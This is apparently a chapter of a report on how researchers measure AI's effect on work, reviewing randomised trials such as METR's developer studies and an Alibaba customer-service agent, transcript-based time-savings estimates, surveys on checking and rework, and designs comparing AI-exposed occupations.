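Other companies' experience matches Anthropic's most closely in hiring. In 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic heard about reduced hiring but few layoffs. As customers, these companies are likely to use AI more than most. Denmark's payroll records, a more independent source, also show that the gap between firms that adopted AI early and other firms came from slower hiring rather than layoffs. The direction of change at Anthropic may therefore be a better guide to other firms than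 its size or speed. No comparable evidence supports applying the six-to-one ratio to other companies, even those that make software.

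## What do randomised experiments find, and why are they getting harder to run?

Anthropic's engineers chose when to start using agents, so it is hard to know how much of their extra code the agents caused. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which people use AI, or which tasks they use it for. The groups being compared then have similar mixes of enthusiasts and sceptics, and of easy and hard tasks. If their results differ by more than chance would produce, AI is the likely cause. Such experiments help estimate one term in the accounting formula, the gain among adopters.

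### Randomising tasks, workers or teams

Researchers can randomise tasks, so that each person does some with AI and others without it. Differences between people then matter much less, so a small number of participants may be enough. They can also randomise workers, so that each person has AI for the whole job or not at all. This also captures changes in how people organise their day, but it takes a larger sample because people differ so much. For example, if workers' output has a standard deviation of 50% of the average, an experiment with 50 workers in each group would have a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points and would probably miss a gain of 10%.

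Randomising tasks can give the wrong result when one task affects another. A support worker whose AI handles half her chats has more time for the other half. If those are the comparison group, they improve too, and the experiment understates what AI did. One worker's use of AI can also affect a colleague's work, for example if programmers without AI have to review the extra code from those who have it.

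Randomising whole teams, offices or firms keeps such effects within one group, but it is very expensive. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), which proposes simulated employees as a partial substitute, notes that the firms willing to run such experiments tend to be large and well resourced. Most employees work in smaller workplaces, which these experiments don't cover.

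Researchers usually randomise access to AI, because they can't make people use it. Suppose access reduces the time spent on email by an average of one hour a week, but only half the people with access use the tool. If access doesn't affect the others, users save an average of two hours a week. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the one-hour figure.

### The early workplace studies

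The best-known study of AI at work, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, used the gradual introduction of a conversational assistant among 5,172 customer support workers instead of random assignment. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. This method works if the order in which workers got the assistant was unrelated to how their productivity would otherwise have changed.

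In field experiments at several firms, Cui and colleagues found that coding assistants raised output by 26% on average, with larger gains for developers who had joined more recently, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Dillon and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on an office assistant with 7,137 workers at 66 organisations. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) reports that active users spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but that the researchers found no wider change in how people divided their time between tasks.

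These studies tested tools that suggest text or answer questions, so they are mainly of historical interest now that agents can carry out whole tasks. Their finding that novices gain most may not apply to agents, because a novice can learn from an assistant's suggestions but may be worse than an expert at spotting mistakes in an agent's finished work.

A more recent experiment shows why researchers need to measure quality as well as speed. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) randomly assigned 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company to do three tasks with or without generative AI. AI made them faster at all three. It improved the quality of their work when they presented existing knowledge or created something new, but reduced it when they looked for information. It also tended to narrow the quality gap between workers on the first two kinds of task, but widened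 it on the information task.

### An agent in Alibaba's customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that dealt directly with customers of Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace. Taobao had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024. They were remote gig workers, and Alibaba paid them per chat.

Alibaba assigned 302 of the experiment's 647 workers to supervise the agent, which handled chats about standard problems. These workers still answered all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. Wang and colleagues measured how each group's results changed between the first two weeks of August 2024 and the remaining 17 days, when the agent was in use. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were suitable for the agent.

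The average chat became 3.2% shorter. There was no significant change in customers' ratings or in how many contacted Taobao again about the same problem within a week. The effects differed greatly between the two kinds of chat. Those suitable for the agent became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The rest, which people still handled, became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points.

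The human chats probably improved because workers had fewer other chats to handle at the same time. They switched away from these customers less often and for less time. The effect was small, but it applied to 94% of chats. Multiplying each reduction by its share of chats gives about 1 percentage point from the agent's chats and 1.7 from the human ones, so most of the gain in speed may have come from chats that didn't involve the agent. An experiment that randomised chats within each worker's workload could easily have missed that part of the gain.

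The agent often needed help. Wang and colleagues matched each of its 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone:

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software called in the worker because the problem was too hard for the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
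| The worker took over before the software raised an alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software called in the worker because the customer was upset | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

When the agent finished alone, customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so it seems to have solved about as many problems as a person would have, but customers rated it much lower. When the software called in a worker because the customer was upset, the rate of repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. Workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions after taking over these chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a conversation already seems beyond repair, and that bringing them in earlier would help.

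That explanation is plausible, but the comparisons in the table are weaker evidence than the main results. The experiment randomised which workers had the agent, but not which of its chats went badly. Matching accounted for 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but couldn't account for how angry a customer would have become with a human. So some of the poor results for upset customers may be due to the customers themselves.

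Chat length also doesn't measure labour, because Taobao's workers handle about three chats at once and may spend almost no time on a chat that the agent finishes alone. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how many fewer workers Alibaba would need. In 2024, the potential saving from chats that the agent finished alone was small, because they made up only about 2% of the total (35% of 5.8%).

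### What AI replaces in an experiment

The size of an effect depends on what the comparison group has instead of AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments in which an online retailer randomised customers rather than workers. In one experiment from 2023, 44,614 customers who asked a question got either an AI agent or an automatic reply that no customer service was available. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that the AI agent raised sales by 16.3%. Since nobody would otherwise have answered these customers, the result shows that AI can do useful extra work, but it doesn't show that AI can sell as well as a person.

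*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an agent made 50% more ads per worker, with better text but worse images. Because these teams had only one human worker, they could achieve that 50% gain by making three-quarters as many ads as a team of two people.

Some experiments randomise knowledge about AI rather than access to it. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning showed a random subset of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. Adoption therefore depends partly on whether a firm knows what AI is good for. The same models could produce larger gains as that knowledge spreads, although the number of uses doesn't measure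 their value.

### METR's first study of developers

AI helped in most of these experiments, but one that METR ran between February and June 2025 found the opposite, and it became one of the most widely cited results in this field. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and modify). The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

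1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug. There were 246 tasks in total, which took an average of two hours each.
2. The developer predicted how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether she could use AI for it. If so, she could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
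4. She did the task, usually recording her screen, and submitted the code for review.
5. She reported how long it had taken, including the time to make any changes that the reviewer asked for.

Becker and colleagues then estimated the change in time due to AI:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

They estimated *S* at +19%, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty due to chance, ran from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take an average of 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but developers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning experts a 38% reduction.

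Developers in the study defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, which is an important strength. Earlier experiments counted lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed changes to a program), all of which can increase without more work getting done.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the likely causes were specific to this setting. For example, the developers already knew the code very well, so AI had less to add. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The study is therefore good evidence about experts working on familiar, complex projects with the tools of early 2025, but not about programmers in general.

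Its more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. This is a problem for any estimate of AI's benefits based on workers' own reports.

### Why the second study failed

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It used a similar design and covered more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, including some newer and smaller than those in the first experiment. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

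Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that some people nevertheless reported the study as showing an 18% productivity boost. That reading also leaves out METR's own view of the data. METR (2026) considers both estimates unreliable, and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, for several reasons:

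- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI for it. One finished none of those tasks.
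- Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The last problem can reverse the result. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, does unrelated work for 45 minutes while it runs, then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task would have taken her 40 minutes without AI. With AI, it took 50% longer from start to finish, but it took over 60% less of her own time. Her own time is a better measure of labour, but it is harder to record accurately, and switching between tasks may slow her down on both.

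One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. To see how much this could matter, take a developer with ten tasks:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Submitted to the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes in familiar code | 8 | 2 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Large tasks that suit AI | 2 | 10 | 2 | No |

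Across all ten tasks, AI would cut her time from 36 hours to 19.2, a reduction of 47%. The study includes only the small fixes, so it measures a reduction of 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen which tasks to submit. METR's statistical method uses proportional changes, which gives long tasks less weight, but the true reduction by that method would still be about 30%.

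Developers refusing to take part has the same effect. Suppose AI would save half the working time of the 30% who refuse, but only 5% for the 70% who take part. The average saving across all developers is 18.5%, but the study again finds 5%.

These examples assume that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The first study gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. But developers can be wrong about AI's average effect and still be right that it helps more with one task than another. So METR's view that its estimate is probably too low is reasonable, though the data can't show by how much.

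Refusing to work without AI is also evidence that people value it. These developers turned down $50 an hour for work on projects of their own choosing. But they may have refused because working without AI is tedious rather than slow. One who was invited back wrote, "I really like using AI!" A researcher could learn more by randomly varying the pay and recording how many people accept each offer. If the pay needed to persuade people to work without AI rose from year to year, it would show that they valued AI more, even if nobody could measure the time saved.

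### Other ways to run the experiment

METR listed six alternatives, including higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. These two changes would probably persuade more people to take part. If tasks averaged two hours, as in the first study, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 for 800 tasks would cost about $160,000 more. That is affordable for a large study. However, researchers learn little from a short experiment about how people adapt to a tool over time.

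Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but every participant would have to risk having no AI at all. More developers would probably refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more participants to detect the same effect.

Three of the alternatives METR plans to use don't need a group working without AI. The first is testing agents working alone, which METR already does. The second is questionnaires, although METR (2026) has found reasons to doubt the size of the gains people report. The third is observational data such as transcripts, from which METR (2026) derived what it considers a soft upper bound on uplift.

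The remaining option is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't choose which tasks to do. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) reports a pilot of this design in which everyone used AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached after eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speedup.

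Nobody has to work without AI in this design, so people have less reason to refuse. But it measures the gain from one model to another, not the gain from using AI at all. METR could repeat the experiment with each new model and multiply the ratios to track progress, much as statisticians link price indices when products change. However, progress on making a script faster may not match progress on other work. A 1.8-fold speedup also doesn't mean 1.8 times as much value, because the last improvements to a script may be worth very little.

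### The 19 days without Fable 5

Sometimes an outside event takes AI away from people who would not volunteer to give it up. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension with 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Developers' public pull requests on GitHub often name the model used. The share of the first group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and most of these developers switched to Opus 4.8.

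The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5 than during the suspension (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found no significant rise in that share among developers who switched to newer models in five other upgrades.

The design deals well with refusals because the developers didn't choose to lose the model. Its weakness is its outcome measure, the share of pull requests that were merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95%, so a merge rarely meant that somebody else had approved the work. The merge rate was also already about 93% before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement, and it doesn't measure how long a change took to write.

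The number of pull requests is a better sign. The Fable 5 users opened about 5.0 a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the model's release and 5.2 after access returned. This is some evidence against a dramatic loss of output, although Hua had no reliable comparison group for it. In a similar comparison for the other upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%. The data therefore don't exclude a 10% gain, which would be valuable from one upgrade, so the title's claim that better models "did not get more work done" is too strong.

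This also doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because a developer using AI could finish the same pull requests in much less time. Researchers would need to record how long people work to find out whether that happens. A company that already logs its staff's hours could easily study the next long outage this way.

### Experiments are narrow, short and soon out of date

Even a perfect experiment on individual tasks would miss effects elsewhere in the firm. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output and employment changed by less than this gain would imply. With agents, this was because code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. METR's developers reported their own time but not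 their reviewers' time, so this kind of experiment could find a large saving even if the team gains little.

Chen and Stratton's data aren't randomised, so firms may have adopted the tools when their workload was already changing. The bottleneck may also be temporary if firms reorganise their reviews or AI takes over part of them.

Effects on other firms are even harder to measure. If an AI sales agent raises one shop's sales by 10%, some of the extra sales may have come from its competitors. Giving the same agent to every shop could then raise total sales by much less than 10%. An experiment within one shop can't show how many of the extra sales were taken from other shops.

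Most experiments also end before people and firms have had time to adapt. The Alibaba experiment lasted 17 days, and the company gave the agent to all its workers the day after it ended, so no comparison group remained for measuring longer-term effects. Nielsen writes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the startup experiment took place within a three-month programme. Harvard Business School researchers planned only ten days for *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a registered trial at a large company in February 2026. A short trial may understate the benefits of a tool that takes months to learn. It may also miss harms that build up slowly, such as workers losing skills they no longer practise.

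Publication adds further delay. Wang and colleagues published the Alibaba results 21 months after the experiment ended. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on AI and teamwork by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), appeared in a journal in June 2026, more than a year after the working paper. Models can also improve a great deal while a trial is running. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a registered field experiment that compares individuals and teams with and without AI, is due to run from July 2026 to February 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, they will be about four times as long at the end of that experiment as at the start.

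## Does time saved equal value produced?

METR (2026) found that many developers no longer want to work without AI, so some researchers instead use records of work people did with AI and have a model estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. They divide that estimate by the time people spent to get the time-savings factor. If a task took 12 minutes and would otherwise have taken an hour, the factor is 5, an 80% saving in time.

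However, the accounting formula requires the gain in output, and a time-savings factor of 5 rarely means five times as much output. People spend only part of their day on the tasks that AI speeds up, and the extra work they take on may be worth less than what they did before.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) applied this method to 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools would have needed, and how long the user spent, including time to read, think and type. On average, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and people finished them in about 80% less time. The saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports.

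Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates of how long work takes without AI on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Claude saw only a title and a description, but it ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own advance estimates did (a correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, against 0.50). Claude could rank tasks well and still overestimate how long they all take. If the average task would have taken 42 minutes without AI, rather than the estimated 84, the saving would be 60%. Tamkin and McCrory didn't similarly check how long users spent working with Claude, and the conversations don't show what users did afterward, such as correcting its work.

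To get from single tasks to the US economy, Tamkin and McCrory took four steps:

1. Claude estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time among its O\*NET tasks.
2. Each task received a weight equal to its share of all US wages.
3. The gain on each task was the natural logarithm of its time-savings factor, or zero if the task didn't appear in the sample.
4. They added up the weighted gains and spread the total over ten years, on the assumption that the whole economy would be using AI by then.

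The headline result is that annual US labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points, which would double the rate since 2019. Tamkin and McCrory don't present this as a forecast, because it doesn't account for the actual pace of adoption or any improvement in the models.

METR condenses the calculation into one line:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR describes this as a gain of roughly 17%. The 0.11 is the share of US work, weighted by wages, made up of tasks for which people regularly use Claude (about 11%). The 5 is the speedup from an 80% time saving. Spread over ten years, 0.177 is about 1.8% a year, which matches the headline figure.

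The logarithm contains an assumption about what people do with the time they save. If they only did the same work as before, total working time would fall by 8.8% (80% of 11%), and the same hours would yield 9.6% more output. The formula instead assumes that people keep spending 11% of their time on the faster tasks and complete five times as many of them, with each extra one worth less than the last. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows how much this matters when AI makes 10% of a person's work five times faster:

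| How easily the faster tasks can replace other work | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Not at all, because output needs every task in fixed proportions | 8.7% |
| Just enough that people keep spending 10% of their time on them | 17.5% |
| More easily, so people shift time towards them | 40% |
| Perfectly, so people can drop everything else | 400% |

Anthropic later tested some of these assumptions in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index. When it multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's estimated success rate, the result fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for API use. When it also assumed that the tasks within an occupation are poor substitutes for each other, the estimates fell to 0.8 for chat and 0.6 for API use.

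The cutoff for rare tasks makes an even bigger difference. For the January edition, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of 1 million conversations. It chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the second 1.8 doesn't independently confirm the first. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year.

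METR's more basic objection concerns the factor of 5. People bring Claude the work it speeds up most, but the calculation applies the saving to everything in the same O\*NET task. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week writing memos and letters. For two of those hours she summarises documents, which Claude makes five times faster. Claude doesn't speed up the other eight, which depend on things only she knows. Her ten hours fall to 8.4, so the factor for the whole task is about 1.2. For this reason, METR thinks the 17% is likely too high.

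### Coding transcripts at METR and OpenAI

METR also tried the method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its own technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful results. METR instructed it to leave out failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. METR measured the time staff spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, and counted each period once even if several agents were running.

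The time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents working at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. The count of ten-minute periods can be too high or too low. Reading an agent's code for half an hour without typing may add no time, but a one-word reply adds ten minutes.

METR compared the judge's estimates with only 34 made by its staff. The judge's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually too high. One reason is that the judge tends to count a session as a success when the person closes it without complaining. It also can't detect when a new session is a second attempt at something that failed in an earlier one.

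Even with a perfect judge, METR would regard the factors as soft upper bounds on its staff's productivity gains. Someone who spends four hours coding at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so her overall factor is 2.5. People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. One employee reviewed eight pull requests for the study and found that 3.5 were of this kind, accounting for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken without AI. The bounds are soft because someone might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though METR doubts that this applies to its staff.

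The most extreme session had a time-savings factor of 196. The user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a task that would take a person 13 hours by the judge's estimate. Few people would spend that long on it. Most would probably look at three or four tools and pick one.

Epoch AI used a similar method to study OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose own code is public. Three models estimated how long an engineer would need to write each merged pull request without AI, and Epoch took the median estimate. It then added up the hours for each day on which one of 41 core contributors worked on the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

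That 2% is only two days out of 101. The larger samples from the second half of 2025 give a more reliable starting point of about 1%, so the increase looks real. The level is less certain, because the highest of the three estimates for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. But even if all the estimates were double the true values, 8% of days would still contain more than 12 hours' worth of work. Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

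### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR described three measures of uplift that people often confuse. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output has become.

Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents (A) and programs (B). Without AI, she completes one document or one program per hour, so she produces four of each. AI then makes her five times faster at programs but no faster at documents. If the value of her day is √(A × B), she needs some of both. She still does best by spending four hours on each, and now produces four documents and 20 programs.

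| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | Four of each took 8 hours and would now take 4.8 | 1.67 |
| In value | √(4 × 20) ≈ 8.94, compared with √(4 × 4) = 4 | 2.24 |
| On new tasks | Her present output takes 8 hours and would have taken 24 | 3 |

The uplift in value lies between the uplift on a worker's old tasks and the uplift on her new ones. If AI lets her produce 1.67 times as much of her old mix in the same eight hours and she chooses a different mix, the new mix must be worth at least that much to her. Before AI, she could have produced a third of her present output in a day. She chose her old mix instead, so it must have been worth at least a third of what she produces now, which means the value of her output has at most tripled.

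*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that this order holds when people choose their tasks to get the most value and doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. People also have to know how much AI speeds up each task, which is a strong condition, given that developers in METR's first experiment thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

Value and new-task uplift can differ enormously when AI lets people quickly do tasks that nobody did before. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". If a Cadillac suddenly cost as much as a Toyota, many Toyota drivers would buy one. They would have a better car, but the improvement would be worth less to them than the old price difference, which they had never been willing to pay. One *Formal Uplift* author began building personal apps when Claude could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each would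 once have taken him months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

People's choices put limits on the value of work they would not have done without AI. Suppose a researcher has an agent make an interactive chart in half an hour that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. If she chose sensibly, the chart is worth at least half an hour of her time. If she would never have made it by hand, it is worth less than 20 hours, so a time-savings factor, which counts the full 20 hours, overstates its value.

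The factors from METR's and Epoch's coding data estimate uplift on new tasks, so they should exceed the gain in value. Anthropic's estimate combines the pre-AI mix of work with the savings on tasks that people now choose to bring to Claude. Such a mixture could be too high or too low. METR thinks the tasks in its randomised experiments fall somewhere between old and new, because developers chose the work when AI was already available.

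Even a correct figure for the value each person produces may overstate the gain to an organisation. Kwa gives the example of AI research, which needs computing power as well as people. He cites an estimate that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' effective labour to the power of 0.55. By that estimate, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make research only 1.77 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

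### What technical workers say

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI let them work 3 times faster. METR also asked about value in three ways, including how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

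The gain in speed was larger than the gain in value, as theory predicts, and METR had expected an even larger gap. For example, if someone spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, her overall speed factor is 3.9, even if AI helps with nothing else and the website is of little use.

The answers about value may still be too high. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. It also found the claims of two others suspicious. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in METR's first experiment. They may also be overcorrecting, or they may do different work from the other groups.

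Two of the questions should have produced matching answers but didn't, which is another warning sign. People may find it hard to imagine their job without AI. The sample isn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

In answer to one fixed wording of the question, respondents put their value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. They gave all three answers at the same time, recalling the 2025 figure and guessing the 2027 one, so the increase is not a trend measured over time. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts were accurate.

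### Checking and rework

Quartz reports that 85% of 3,200 employees surveyed in North America, Europe and Asia said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. But about 37% of the saved time went to correcting, clarifying or rewriting AI output. At that rate, an employee who saves four hours keeps about two and a half. The survey comes from Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts the rework at about a week and a half per employee per year.

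In a survey co-written by Paul Leonardi of UC Santa Barbara, AI users said they saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. If respondents hadn't already subtracted this work from the 11 hours, they saved less than five hours a week.

Skipping the checks makes AI look more productive. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other sends it off after six minutes without checking it. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes, but somebody else will have to deal with the wrong figures.

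Lijo proposes measuring the time saved and the extra errors together, then calculating how costly an error can be before AI stops being worthwhile:

Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if fixing an error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours.

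Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a problem the researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. At those rates, using GPT-4 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than losing 47 minutes of a consultant's time, and a wrong answer to a client could easily do more.

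Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that AI could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but that counts only the model's time. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. If every draft were acceptable, an expert would work 404 / 113.5 ≈ 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If she had to redo every draft that graders hadn't preferred to the human version, she would work only 1.12 times as fast. The review times come from graders, who may have read more closely than a busy manager would.

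In a small experiment, Lijo varied how much AI reviewers trusted the drafts they were checking. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and the reviewers knew it, no errors got through. When they were told the rate was only 3%, they usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment shows how misplaced trust can appear in the data as time saved, but it tested a single model with explicit instructions about costs, so it doesn't show how people behave.

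### Better work in the same time

Time measures can also understate what AI contributes. In one experiment that Lijo reviews, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case than those without it, but scored 6.5 percentage points higher on their reasoning. Judged by time alone, this is a loss, but the extra time could be worthwhile if the better reasoning helps patients enough, which the score doesn't measure. In a writing experiment, people with AI finished in 40% less time and also received higher grades, so the time saved was only part of the benefit.

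Many users say that AI changes what they produce as well as how fast they work. In Anthropic's survey for its June 2026 Economic Index, 86% of users reported gains in speed, 82% in scope and 69% in quality, and 27% said they saved money on services they would otherwise have bought. These are the opinions of people who chose to use Claude and to answer the survey. The wider scope may include many Cadillac tasks, but it may also include work that was always valuable and that users lacked the skill to do.

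Researchers could distinguish time saved from value produced by observing what people give up to keep using AI for a task. Cunningham suggests adding a small artificial delay, such as five minutes of form-filling before an AI tool starts. If people then stop making interactive charts, the charts were worth little more than the time they already took. If people put up with an hour's delay for a legal translation, the translation is worth at least that hour.

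METR asked its respondents a similar question about AI as a whole, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and partly because most of the benefit of an employee's work goes to the employer. It suggests making the choice real by taking AI away from some participants for a month, and asking employers how much they would need in return to allow this.

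## Do jobs, wages and output show an effect yet?

If AI saves workers time or lets them produce more, firms should eventually sell more, employ fewer people or change what they pay. Payroll records and official statistics cover these outcomes for millions of people, including those who never use AI, and don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. But interest rates, trade policy and much else also affect these outcomes. So far, employers in the US and France have cut back on hiring young people for jobs that AI can assist, but economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Average pay and US productivity growth show no clear effect.

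### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

Most studies compare occupations with high and low exposure scores before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

Estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally. The remaining difference is AI's effect only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. That is a strong assumption, because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, the others are mostly physical or in-person jobs, and several other events could have affected office jobs in the same period.

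| Other explanation | Why it could look like AI | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rose from March 2022 | Firms cut hiring plans months before ChatGPT came out | Compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates |
| The pandemic hiring boom ended | Employers that had hired too many office workers stopped hiring | See whether the gap stops widening once it is back to its pre-pandemic level |
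| Offshoring | Work done on a computer can move abroad | Look at exposed jobs that people have to do on site |
| Remote work | Juniors are harder to train from a distance | Compare jobs with similar amounts of remote work |
| Disrupted education | Recent graduates may be less well prepared | Compare occupations with similar shares of graduates |

The design also measures only how employment in exposed occupations changes relative to less exposed ones. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and ten move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. Employment is then 90 in the exposed group and 110 in the other, which is a relative decline of 18% even though all 200 people still have jobs.

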